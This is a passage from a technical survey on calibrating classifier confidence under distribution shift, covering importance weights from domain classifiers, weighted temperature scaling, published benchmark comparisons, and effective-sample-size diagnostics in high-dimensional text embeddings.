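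They also compared sorted probabilities with embeddings on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, using clean photographs as the source. The table gives the average error of the estimated error rate, in percentage points, for two image networks. "Separable" means that a classifier could distinguish clean from corrupted embeddings with an AUROC of at least 0.95.

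| Network and shift | True error rate | No weights | Embedding weights | Sorted-probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, overlapping | 23.6% | 14.7 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, separable | 77.0% | 68.1 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| WideResNet, overlapping | 7.9% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, separable | 17.4% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

The coarser representation was better in every row, and it was still better overall with three other types of domain classifier. But when clean and corrupted embeddings were nearly separable, neither kind of weight came close to the truth for EfficientNet-B0.

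Meghrazi and Li repeated the test for lists of the two or three most probable labels, counting an error when the list missed the right one. The sorted-probability weights still underestimated the error rate in 62 of the 90 settings overall. The networks' confidence stayed high on many corrupted images, so they were wrong more often there than on clean images with similar probabilities. Meghrazi and Li roughly measured this change, which requires target labels, and found that its correlation with the remaining error was about 0.95. They leave open whether a representation between the two extremes would do better.

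The evidence for text is thinner. Lin, Li and colleagues computed weights from 384-dimensional sentence embeddings of MMLU exam questions, treating each of 17 subjects as a domain. They used the weights for conformal prediction, which returns a list of answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. For all 16 language models, the weighted lists typically contained the right answer more often than the unweighted ones. Results were similar across three embedding models and three classifiers, but all the embeddings were general-purpose sentence embeddings, so the comparison provides little evidence about coarser features. The method also lengthens the lists as a precaution, which helps even when the weights are poor. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) also uses a rich representation, from the RoBERTa-large language model, but applies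 the weights to select or reweight training texts.

Another option, which Park and colleagues use, is to train the features until source and target are hard to distinguish. This may remove real differences in difficulty between the domains along with superficial ones.

### What a representation leaves out

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) work out how much harm a missing feature can cause. They distinguish variables that lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labeled it, from variables that are in the text but are lost in the representation.

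They define a "short" weight, computed from the representation alone, and a "long" weight, computed from the full text and the outside variables. In the same way, a short and a long predictor give the expected loss of an example. Covariate shift holds for the long variables but may fail for the short ones. With exact short weights, the estimated target loss then falls below the true one by

E_source[(long loss − short loss) · (long weight − short weight)].

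In the easy/hard example, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the score is the only feature. The short loss is 0.16 and the short weight is 1 for every question. The long loss and long weight are 0.1 and 0.25 for easy questions, and 0.4 and 4 for hard ones. The shortfall is 0.8 × (−0.06) × (−0.75) + 0.2 × 0.24 × 3 = 0.18, which equals the gap between the target error rate of 0.34 and the source rate of 0.16. An omitted variable does no harm if it has no effect on the loss, or if it has the same distribution in both domains given the other features.

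Without the omitted variables the developer cannot compute this product. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael therefore bound its size by

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

σ² is the mean squared error of the short loss predictor, and ν² is the average squared short weight. Both can be estimated from the data. C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would add to the variation of the weights, and ρ measures how strongly the two effects are correlated. The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the bound needs the ordinary correlation, which is larger in absolute value. C_Y, C_D and ρ have to be assumed, though a developer can get a rough idea of them by removing some known features and measuring the effect.

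The main experiment used MATH, a set of competition problems, as the source and two altered versions of it as the targets. MATH-P-Simple changes surface details such as the numbers, and MATH-P-Hard changes the logic needed for the solution. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model whose training data probably included MATH but not the altered problems. They estimated its performance on the targets by combining importance weights with a predictor of the loss. They overestimated its performance on both targets, and by more on MATH-P-Hard.

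They also compared representations, from simple word lists and small language models such as BERT to GPT-4.1 itself. For MATH-P-Hard, GPT-4.1 gave a much larger ν² than the others, indicating a substantial difference from MATH. Most of the others gave a value close to 1, as if the two sets were almost the same. Weights close to 1 can therefore mean either that nothing has changed or that the representation cannot capture the change. One of the word lists gave a negative ν², which is impossible for an average of squares, so the estimate had failed.

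To measure the strength of the omitted variables, they raised the assumed value of ρ · C_Y · C_D until the bound matched GPT-4.1's actual performance on the target. The required value was much larger for MATH-P-Hard than for MATH-P-Simple under every representation. Since this procedure uses target labels, it measures the strength after the fact and doesn't test whether a developer could have guessed it. In separate training experiments, the most useful assumed value was about 0.8 on a set of sentences rated for emotion and 0.06 on a set of hate-speech comments, so a value that suits one dataset can be much too high or too low for another.

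Prior exposure to the source questions is an especially troublesome omitted variable for language models. A model that has memorized a public benchmark will do better on those questions than on equally difficult new ones. Whether the model has memorized a question can't be determined from its text, so no embedding can correct for this. It is safer to use source questions written after the model was trained.

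### Direct estimators of the ratio

Some methods estimate the weights without training a classifier. Kernel mean matching chooses weights for the source texts so that the weighted average of their features matches the average features of the target. In the easy/hard example, with difficulty as the feature, hard questions must make up 80% of the weighted source, which again gives weights of 4 and 0.25. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) models the weight as a function of the features and fits that function by maximizing its average logarithm over the target texts while keeping its average over the source texts at 1.

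Least-squares fitting minimizes the mean squared difference between the modeled weight ŵ and the true weight w. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square gives

E_source[(ŵ − w)²] = E_source[ŵ²] − 2 · E_target[ŵ] + a constant,

and the developer can estimate both averages from unlabeled texts.

These methods avoid the odds formula, so they don't need the constant or a calibrated classifier. They still need a representation and overlap, and a variable missing from the features causes the same error as before. They can also overfit, and *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which lists kernel mean matching and KLIEP among its options, cross-fits whichever estimator it uses. Standard kernel mean matching is awkward to cross-fit because it weights only the source texts it was given and gives no function for weighting new ones. Least-squares fitting targets the mean squared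 error of the weights, which improved in Meghrazi and Li's bean experiments while the estimated error rate got worse.

A classifier is usually more convenient for text. Standard software can train one on any set of features, and a very high AUROC on held-out texts is an early sign that source and target barely overlap.

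## Fitting the temperature on weighted examples

With a score, a label and a weight for every source example, the developer can find the temperature by a one-dimensional search. The quantity to minimize is the weighted log loss,

L(T) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(T) / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where ℓᵢ(T) is the log loss of example i after rescaling with T. Because no weight is negative, L is still a convex function of 1/T, so simple bisection works. For a single score s, let u = logit(s), b = 1/T and c = sigmoid(b·u), the rescaled score. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

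1. Set limits for b, for example 0.05 and 20.
2. At the midpoint, compute the slope Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(cᵢ − yᵢ).
3. If the slope is positive, b is too large, so make the midpoint the new upper limit. If it is negative, make the midpoint the new lower limit.
4. After about twenty rounds, stop and return T = 1/b.

With several answer options, the term uᵢ(cᵢ − yᵢ) becomes the average logit under the rescaled probabilities minus the logit of the correct option, and the rest stays the same.

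A search that ends at one of its limits is a warning sign. If b ends at the upper limit, the wrong answers carry almost no weight and the fit is pushing confidence toward 1. If b ends at the lower limit, the weighted accuracy is probably below the lowest confidence that a temperature can produce. For example, when every score is 0.9 and the weighted accuracy is 0.4, raising the temperature without limit only brings the confidence down to 0.5.

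### The condition at the minimum

At the minimum the slope is zero, so

Σ wᵢuᵢcᵢ = Σ wᵢuᵢyᵢ.

If every answer has the same score, u cancels and the rescaled confidence equals the weighted accuracy, as in the easy/hard example. If the scores differ, confidence and accuracy match only after weighting by u, so the average confidence can differ slightly from the accuracy. In the earlier variant with scores of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.90 on hard ones, the weighted fit gave T = 3.25, which makes the average confidence on the target 0.673, compared with an accuracy of 0.66.

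It helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, as Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, do for ordinary temperature scaling. Right answers favor a low temperature and wrong answers a high one. With weights, the two groups balance when

Σ over wrong answers of w·u·c = Σ over right answers of w·u·(1 − c).

At a rescaled confidence of 0.95, one wrong answer offsets 19 right answers with the same score and weight in the fit. The fitted temperature therefore depends heavily on the weights of the wrong answers, and there may be few of them.

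### Using the Brier score instead

The Brier score adds a factor to each term of the slope, which becomes, up to a constant,

Σ wᵢuᵢ · cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) · (cᵢ − yᵢ).

The factor c(1 − c) is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but 0.01 at 0.99, so very confident mistakes have less influence. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9, while its Brier score can't exceed 1. A wrong label on a heavily weighted example therefore affects the Brier score less than the log loss.

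If one temperature makes confidence match accuracy at every score, it minimizes both losses. Otherwise the two losses give different temperatures, though often similar ones. In the example with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, the Brier score gives T = 3.33 instead of 3.25. The Brier score isn't convex in 1/T and can have more than one local minimum, so evaluating it on a grid of temperatures is safer than using bisection.

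### The bound of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues minimize a weighted Brier score, but their weights differ from the importance weights by one half. The difference comes from a bound that allows for errors in the estimated weights.

Let ŵ be the estimated weight and ℓ the squared error of a single correctness score, which lies between 0 and 1. The target loss splits into a part the developer can compute and a part that depends on the unknown true weight w:

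E_target[ℓ] = E_source[ŵ·ℓ] + E_source[(w − ŵ)·ℓ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the unknown part is at most the square root of E_source[ℓ²] · E_source[(w − ŵ)²]. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so

E_source[(w − ŵ)·ℓ] ≤ ½ E_source[ℓ²] + ½ E_source[(w − ŵ)²].

Since ℓ is between 0 and 1, ℓ² is at most ℓ. Replacing ℓ² with ℓ and adding the two parts gives

E_target[ℓ] ≤ E_source[(ŵ + ½)·ℓ] + ½ E_source[(w − ŵ)²].

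If ĝ is the domain classifier's probability that an example comes from the source domain, then ŵ = 1/ĝ − 1. Park and colleagues use the weight ŵ + ½ = 1/ĝ − ½.

With several classes, the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer can be as large as 2, when the model puts all its probability on a wrong class. The step from ℓ² to ℓ must then use the bound ℓ² ≤ 2ℓ, so the added 1/2 becomes 1.

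The last term is half the mean squared error of the weights. The earlier limit on that error, with its factor of 2(1 + U)⁴, comes from the following steps. If g is the correct probability of "source", then

w − ŵ = 1/g − 1/ĝ = (ĝ − g)/(g·ĝ).

Suppose that neither the true nor the estimated weights exceed U. Both g and ĝ are then at least 1/(1 + U), so the denominator is at least 1/(1 + U)². Squaring gives

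(w − ŵ)² ≤ (1 + U)⁴ · (ĝ − g)².

This still has to be averaged over the source, whereas the classifier trains on an even mixture of source and target. The source density is at most twice the density of the mixture, which adds a factor of 2 and cancels the ½. The average of (ĝ − g)² over the mixture is the amount by which the classifier's Brier score exceeds its lowest possible value. The complete bound is therefore

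E_target[ℓ] ≤ E_source[(1/ĝ − ½)·ℓ] + (1 + U)⁴ · (excess Brier score of the domain classifier).

This bound is too loose to use as a guarantee. Even for U = 4, an excess Brier score of 0.01 adds 6.25 to the bound, although the loss can't exceed 1. But the bound does justify training the domain classifier and fitting the temperature in two stages. Its last term doesn't contain the temperature, so Park and colleagues first train the domain classifier to minimize its own Brier score, then hold it fixed and fit the temperature with the weights 1/ĝ − ½. They also rescale the domain classifier with a separate temperature. In their notation the temperature multiplies the logits, so it corresponds to 1/T here.

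### What the extra half does

With exact weights, the objective of Park and colleagues is

E_source[(w + ½)·ℓ] = E_target[ℓ] + ½ E_source[ℓ].

A third of the total weight stays on the unweighted source. In the easy/hard example, where every answer has a confidence of 0.9, a hard question now has a weight of 4.5 instead of 4, and an easy one has 0.75 instead of 0.25. The fitted confidence is (0.66 + ½ · 0.84)/1.5 = 0.72, and the temperature is 2.33 instead of 3.31. The model remains six percentage points overconfident on the target, and neither better weights nor more data would remove this error.

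Including the half makes the fit more stable, because a hard question counts 6 times as much as an easy one instead of 16 times, so mistakes in the weights matter less. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how inaccurate the weights are, and the bound is too loose to settle that. A developer who trusts the weights should leave out the half.

### Training features that hide the domain

The bound assumes a largest weight U, and two sets of images may differ so much that no useful limit exists. Park and colleagues therefore add a step from domain adaptation, the field that adapts models to a new domain without labels. They insert new layers on top of the original network's features and train three parts together:

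- a label predictor, which learns to classify the source images from the new features;
- a domain classifier, which learns to tell source from target from the same features;
- the new layers themselves, which learn to help the label predictor and to mislead the domain classifier.

They then freeze the new layers and train a fresh domain classifier on them, because this gave better weights in practice. To keep training stable, they regularize the domain classifier and stop early if it becomes too confident.

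The original network still predicts the labels, and the new one supplies only the confidence. The procedure fits far more than one parameter, so any gain over plain temperature scaling may come from the new layers rather than the importance weights.

### Results on digits and office objects

Park and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and on SVHN, which contains color photographs of house numbers. They ran each method ten times. The table gives the error rate and the average ECE on the target, in percent. The last column gives the results with the new features added to the weights.

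| Source → target | Error rate | No correction | Plain T | Weighted T | New features, weighted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| USPS → MNIST | 47.4 | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 22.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34.1 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70.4 | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |

Compared with plain temperature scaling, weighting without the new features lowered the ECE greatly from USPS to MNIST and slightly from SVHN to MNIST. It did worse in the other two transfers, and from MNIST to SVHN the ECE more than doubled. With the new features, weighting gave a lower ECE than plain temperature scaling in all four transfers, although from USPS to MNIST the ECE was even lower without them. In that transfer, the new features without weights gave an ECE of 17.1%, so the weights contributed.

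The result from MNIST to SVHN also varied widely between runs that differed only in the randomness of training, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points for weighting alone and 5.6 with the new features. Park and colleagues attribute this variation to the domain classifier. Most MNIST images got weights close to zero, so the temperature depended on a few images whose weights changed from run to run. The weights varied even more from MNIST to USPS, but there the errors seem to have averaged out over many images.

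Weighting showed a different limit in two of the three transfers between photographs of office objects, where it barely reduced the error that plain temperature scaling had added. From images taken with a digital SLR camera to Amazon product images, plain temperature scaling raised the ECE from 35.1% to 66.2%, and weighting lowered it only to 65.9%. From webcam images to Amazon images, plain temperature scaling raised the ECE from 27.5% to 54.6%, and weighting lowered it only to 54.2%. In the third transfer, from Amazon images to webcam images, weighting lowered the ECE from 26.7% to 21.8%.

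A likely cause is the small size of the labeled sets. The SLR set had 74 validation images. The model was wrong on 70% of the Amazon images, and the reported errors imply that its average confidence there was about 96% after plain temperature scaling. We would expect this if the model made almost no mistakes on the 74 images, because the fitted temperature then moves towards zero. Weights can't fix this, because they can only make existing mistakes count more. With the new features, the ECE dropped to 21.4% without weights and 21.3% with them, so nearly all of the improvement came from the features.

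### Pampari and Ermon with exact weights

Pampari and Ermon use the weight w without the added half and apply it to the loss that a calibration method already minimizes. They first illustrate this with isotonic regression on artificial data from two normal distributions. After an unweighted fit, nearly all the target points with a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. With exact weights, the corrected probabilities came close to those from a fit on target labels.

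For a more realistic test, they took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed how often each class occurred. In one pair the class ratio was 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target, which gives weights of 4 and 0.25. They averaged the ECE over ten random splits, here with temperature scaling:

| Class ratio, source → target | No correction | Unweighted T | Exact weights | Target labels |
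|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 → 4:1 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 2:5 → 3:4 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5:1 → 1:3 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 2:3 → 5:1 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In every row, the weighted fit was nearly as good as an oracle fit on target labels. But it also used oracle information, because computing the true weights requires the target's class frequencies.

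Pampari and Ermon call this covariate shift, but a change in class frequencies is, strictly speaking, label shift. The two coincide only if each image fully determines its class. The experiment therefore shows that weighted fitting works when the weights are right for the shift, but it provides no evidence that a domain classifier can find those weights.

They varied one condition at a time, using the same kind of data. As the source and target class ratios moved further apart, the unweighted temperature got worse, but the one fitted with exact weights stayed as good as the one fitted on target labels. With very few labeled source examples, however, the weighted fit could be worse than the unweighted one, plausibly because most of the weight then falls on only a few examples. Random noise in the weights also did harm, and enough of it made the weighted temperature worse than no correction.

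### Pampari and Ermon with estimated weights

In their remaining experiments, Pampari and Ermon estimated the weights with a small neural network. They trained it on features in which source and target overlapped more than in the raw images, because the variance of the weighted loss can grow as the two distributions diverge. They normalized the weights but did not cap them.

The largest experiment used Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles (art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs), which gives twelve transfers. The classifiers had already gone through domain adaptation. Weighted temperature scaling had a lower ECE than plain temperature scaling in 6 of the 12 transfers. From clip art to product images, for example, the ECE fell from 0.079 to 0.064, while from product images to art it rose from 0.038 to 0.085. Averaging over all twelve gives:

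| Method | No correction | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| Platt scaling | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

On average, the estimated weights made no difference to temperature scaling, although, judged by the target labels, a much better temperature existed in most transfers. Weighting helped Platt scaling much more, lowering its ECE in 11 of the 12 transfers and leaving it unchanged in the other. Multiclass Platt scaling is a logistic regression with many parameters, so it can fit the source more closely, and its calibration can worsen more when the inputs change. It can also change the predicted class.

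The smaller experiments were mixed as well. On the digits, again after domain adaptation, weighted temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.154 to 0.108 for the USPS-to-MNIST transfer and from 0.196 to 0.130 for MNIST-to-USPS. On the office objects that Park and colleagues also used, weighting did better in three of six transfers. Most of the average gain came from the transfer from webcam to Amazon images, where the ECE fell from 0.136 to 0.039. Park and colleagues found almost no gain in that transfer, but they used different networks and different features for the weights.

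### Later tests on image networks

Later researchers compared the method of Park and colleagues, under the name CPCS, with other methods and got less favorable results than the original ones. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested it on Office-Home and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 object classes in the ImageNet photographs. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, tested it on nine Office-Home transfers after adapting the classifiers in three ways (CDAN+E, DANN+E and DANN). The table gives the average ECE in percent.

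| Test | No correction | Plain T | Weighted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador and colleagues, Office-Home | 14.0 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Salvador and colleagues, ImageNet-Sketch | 22.3 | 16.1 | 38.8 |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, CDAN+E | 31.3 | 16.8 | 24.5 |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, DANN+E | 29.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, DANN | 24.1 | 13.7 | 22.4 |

Salvador and colleagues also tested weighting on three newer versions of the ImageNet test set, which closely resemble the original. It did worse than plain temperature scaling on all three. On VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs, weighting did better for two of six adapted networks, and for one of them it reduced calibration error from 19.2% to 6.7%. They attribute the failures on corrupted images to poor weights, since networks trained only on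 clean images represent corrupted ones very differently.

The weighted fit can choose a temperature far from the best one, as it did in results that Penso and Goldberger report. With the CDAN+E networks, the best temperature averaged 2.86 over the nine transfers, while plain temperature scaling averaged 1.87 and the weighted fit 1.46. In the transfers from art and from product images to clip art, the best temperatures were 3.61 and 3.49, but the weighted fit gave 0.57 and 0.50. Because these values are below 1, they raised the confidence of networks that were already overconfident. Even without these two transfers, the weighted fit would have been worse than plain scaling, with an average calibration error of 17.2% against 14.1%, measured with equally filled bins.

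Penso and Goldberger also offer an explanation. In the transfer from art to clip art, they sorted the source images by their estimated similarity to the target and divided them into fifths. Accuracy was about the same in every fifth and well above the accuracy on the target. Weights that average 1 change the estimated accuracy only by their covariance with correctness:

weighted accuracy = source accuracy + Cov(w, y).

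In the easy/hard example the covariance is −0.18, which lowers the estimate from 0.84 to 0.66. If accuracy doesn't vary with the weight, the covariance is zero and the weighted estimate is too high by the same amount as the unweighted one. The source images that the domain classifier scored as most like clip art were no harder for the network than the others, so weighting them more heavily could not show how often the network would fail on real clip art.

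Their second objection is that importance weighting uses the target images only to train the domain classifier and ignores the network's confidence on them, which is available without labels. Their own method estimates the target accuracy from the network's performance on altered copies of the source images, then chooses the temperature that makes the confidence on the target match this estimate. Its average ECE on Office-Home was 8% to 10%. The method relies on a different assumption, that accuracy falls by the same proportion at every level of confidence.

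These comparisons come from papers that each propose a competing method, so their authors had little incentive to tune the weighted one. Penso and Goldberger also ran CPCS with code from Wang and colleagues, who had developed a rival method, instead of the original code. The two papers disagree on Office-Home. Weighting matched plain temperature scaling in one and was clearly worse in the other, so the details of the networks or the implementation must matter.

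*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) also tests on digits, using one of MNIST, USPS and SVHN as the target and merging the other two into the source. The comparison includes TransCal, the weighted method of Wang and colleagues, but not the methods of Park and colleagues or Pampari and Ermon. With a DenseNet-40 network, TransCal lowered the ECE relative to plain temperature scaling from 21.6% to 19.8% on MNIST, from 13.1% to 12.1% on USPS and from 77.2% to 72.9% on SVHN. Dong and colleagues' own method trains the network so that images with the same confidence have the same estimated accuracy in both domains. It reduced the ECE to 9.2%, 5.0% and 38.4% on the same targets, but it requires retraining the model, which temperature scaling avoids.

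## Detecting weights that have failed on high-dimensional text

Without target labels, a developer can't directly check whether the fitted temperature is wrong, but the weights and the unlabeled texts provide some warning signs. The most widely used is the effective sample size (ESS), which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give as precise an estimate as the weighted set.

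### Effective sample size

Suppose that n independent quantities all have the same variance σ². Their plain average has variance σ²/n. If they get fixed weights wᵢ instead, the variance of the weighted average is

σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

Setting this equal to σ²/ESS gives

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

In the easy/hard example, a sample of 100 source questions has 80 easy ones with a weight of 0.25 and 20 hard ones with a weight of 4. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 5 + 320 = 325, so the ESS is 100²/325 = 30.8. That is less than a third of the number of labeled examples, even though the shift is moderate and the weights are exactly right.

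The loss makes the temperature imprecise. The weighted accuracy of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.09. An accuracy one standard error lower (0.57) gives a temperature of 7.7, and an accuracy one standard error higher (0.75) gives a temperature of 2.0.

The same formula can be written as ESS = n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In a large sample with exact weights, this becomes n/E_source[w²]. The mean squared weight is 3.25 in the example.

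### When the formula misleads

The derivation of the effective sample size formula treats the weights as fixed and unrelated to the values they multiply. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that neither assumption is true here. They reconstruct the full argument behind the formula, which goes back to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong, and list the approximations it needs.

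The most important one concerns the loss. In large samples, the variance of the weighted average loss is about

(1/n) · E_target[w · (ℓ − L)²],

where L is the average target loss. The ESS formula replaces the average of this product by the product of two averages, which is right only if the weight is unrelated to the squared deviation of the loss. In the easy/hard example the error is small. Answers to hard questions vary more between right and wrong, so the 100 examples are worth 28.5 for estimating accuracy instead of 30.8.

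The error in the fitted temperature can be much larger than the ESS indicates when wrong answers are rare. If source and target are identical, every weight is 1 and the ESS equals n. But if the model is wrong on 1% of the answers, 300 such examples contain about three mistakes, which largely determine the temperature. Elvira and colleagues give the example of estimating the probability of a rare event, where the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer, while the ESS stays at n.

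To include the loss in the ESS, multiply each weight by the size of the quantity to be averaged before computing it. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) credits this version to Art Owen. For temperature scaling, a natural choice is the size of each example's term in the slope, w·|u·(c − y)|. In the easy/hard example this gives an ESS of 25.6, and eight wrong answers to hard questions supply 47% of the total size of these terms.

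The formula also ignores how similar the examples are to each other. Fifty paraphrases of one question count as fifty examples, although the model will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. A developer should therefore remove near-duplicates before computing the ESS.

A low ESS doesn't always mean the weights have failed, either. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution using samples from a wider one, the true ESS was sometimes higher than the formula's estimate, and even higher than n. When the two distributions differed in their means instead, the formula overestimated the ESS in every case, and the error grew with the distance between the means.

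### Why many dimensions destroy overlap

Suppose the source features follow a standard normal distribution in k dimensions and the target features follow the same distribution shifted by a vector δ of length d. The exact weight is

w(x) = exp(δ·x − d²/2).

Over the source, δ·x is normal with mean 0 and variance d², so E[exp(2δ·x)] = exp(2d²) and the mean squared weight is exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²). Therefore

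ESS/n = exp(−d²).

This agrees with the general formula for normal distributions in Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*.

The best domain classifier ranks texts by the score δ·x/d, which has mean 0 in the source, mean d in the target and variance 1 in both. The difference between the scores of a random target text and a random source text has mean d and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

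| AUROC of the best classifier | Distance d | ESS/n | Source examples needed for an ESS of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 58% | 173 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24% | 412 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 3.7% | 2,670 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.45% | 22,400 |
| 0.975 | 2.77 | 0.05% | 217,000 |

Small differences in many dimensions add up to a large distance. Suppose the target differs from the source by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings. In any single dimension the two are almost indistinguishable, with an AUROC of 0.53. Across all 768 dimensions, the squared distance is d² = 768 × 0.01 = 7.68, the AUROC is 0.975, and 10,000 weighted source examples have an effective sample size of about 5. With half as many dimensions, the effective sample size would be about 215.

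In this case, 28 of the 10,000 source examples would carry half the total weight on average. The ESS computed from a single sample of this size is usually several times higher than 5, because the largest weights are so rare that most samples don't include them.

This result comes from a model, not from measurements on text. The dimensions of real embeddings are correlated, and a shift may affect only a few of them. Sanz-Alonso and Wang note that the number of dimensions that matter is often far smaller than the nominal number. The relation between AUROC and ESS also depends on the shape of the distributions. In the easy/hard example, the AUROC is 0.80 but the ESS is 31% of n, rather than the 24% the model gives.

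The ESS can also be much larger at a given AUROC than in the normal model. If the source covers 100 equally common topics and the target is just one of them, that topic gets a weight of 100 and the others get zero. The AUROC is 0.995, at which the ESS in the normal model would be almost zero, but here it is 1% of n. With 10,000 source examples, the developer still has 100 that fit the target exactly.

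A wider target causes the opposite problem. Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula shows that in one dimension, the mean squared weight is infinite once the target's variance is at least twice the source's. If both have the same mean but the target's standard deviation is twice as large, the best classifier has an AUROC of only 0.70. By a rough calculation, 100 source examples then typically give an ESS of about 45, although about 18% of the target lies farther out than any of them. The ESS never falls below 1, so it can't reveal that the weights have infinite variance.

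### Variance, sample size and overlap in theory

These examples are special cases of more general results. The mean squared weight belongs to a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, the Rényi divergences in their exponential form. Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri used this family in 2010 to bound the variance of a weighted loss. Pampari and Ermon and Wang and colleagues both apply the bound to calibration. For a loss between 0 and 1, its simplest form is

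Var_source(w·ℓ) ≤ E_source[w²] − L².

The bound follows because ℓ² is at most 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the bound in the easy/hard example is 3.25 − 0.34² = 3.13, while the true variance is 1.17. Another bound in the family replaces the mean squared weight with the largest weight times the average loss, which gives 4 × 0.34 − 0.34² = 1.24. The log loss has no upper limit, so neither bound applies to it without further conditions.

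Variance may overstate the number of examples needed, because rare samples with enormous errors can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, therefore look at the typical error. They prove that the required sample size is roughly

n ≈ exp(KL), where KL = E_target[log w].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source. The result holds when the log weights of target examples stay close to their average. With a much smaller sample, there is some loss for which the estimate is almost certain to be wrong, because the source sample then contains hardly any examples with the weights typical of the target.

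An example adapted from one of theirs shows the difference between the two criteria. Suppose 50 words each occur independently in half of the source texts and three quarters of the target texts. The typical-error criterion requires about exp(50 × 0.131) = 690 source texts, while the mean squared weight is 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of words, but at different rates. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) finds the same exponential requirement and also analyzes how the estimates behave with fewer samples.

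In the 768-dimensional example, the KL divergence is d²/2 = 3.84, so the typical-error criterion requires only about 47 examples. But the log weight has a standard deviation of 2.8, which makes this threshold uncertain by a factor of about 16 in either direction. The sample of 10,000 may therefore usually give a smaller error than an ESS of 5 suggests, but occasionally a very large one.

In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study the problem in causal inference, where treated and untreated patients correspond to target and source. They assume strict overlap, which means the probability of belonging to one group given the features is always between some η and 1 − η. If the two sets are the same size and η = 0.1, every weight is between 1/9 and 9.

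This condition severely restricts how much the groups can differ. For k uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in means can be at most 2.67/√k. For 768 features that is 0.096, slightly less than the shift in the example above. The limit doesn't shrink this way as features are added if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in the features.

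Under strict overlap, no classifier can have accuracy above 1 − η. If a domain classifier has 98% accuracy on new texts from equally large source and target sets, some weights must therefore be at least 49 or at most 1/49. Only the large weights are a problem, since a tiny weight means that the source text is of a kind rare in the target.

Rich text embeddings pose a dilemma that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes. Having more features usually makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but it also makes overlap less plausible.

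### Two opposite symptoms of separation

When a classifier separates source and target perfectly, the weights can fail in two ways that look very different. Which failure occurs depends on how strongly the developer regularizes the classifier.

Suppose a logistic regression gives four source texts log odds of −4, −5, −6 and −8 for "target" and gives every target text positive log odds. Its AUROC is 1, and multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change that, because the ranking stays the same. A strong penalty makes the coefficients smaller, but without a penalty they keep growing for as long as training continues.

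| Coefficients | Average weight before normalization | Largest share of the weight | ESS (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 0.57 | 29% | 3.9 |
| × 1 | 0.007 | 66% | 2.0 |
| × 3 | 0.000002 | 95% | 1.1 |

In the last row, all four texts look very unlike the target, but normalization gives nearly all the weight to the least dissimilar one. The temperature then depends on whether the model answered that one question correctly. This failure shows up as a low ESS.

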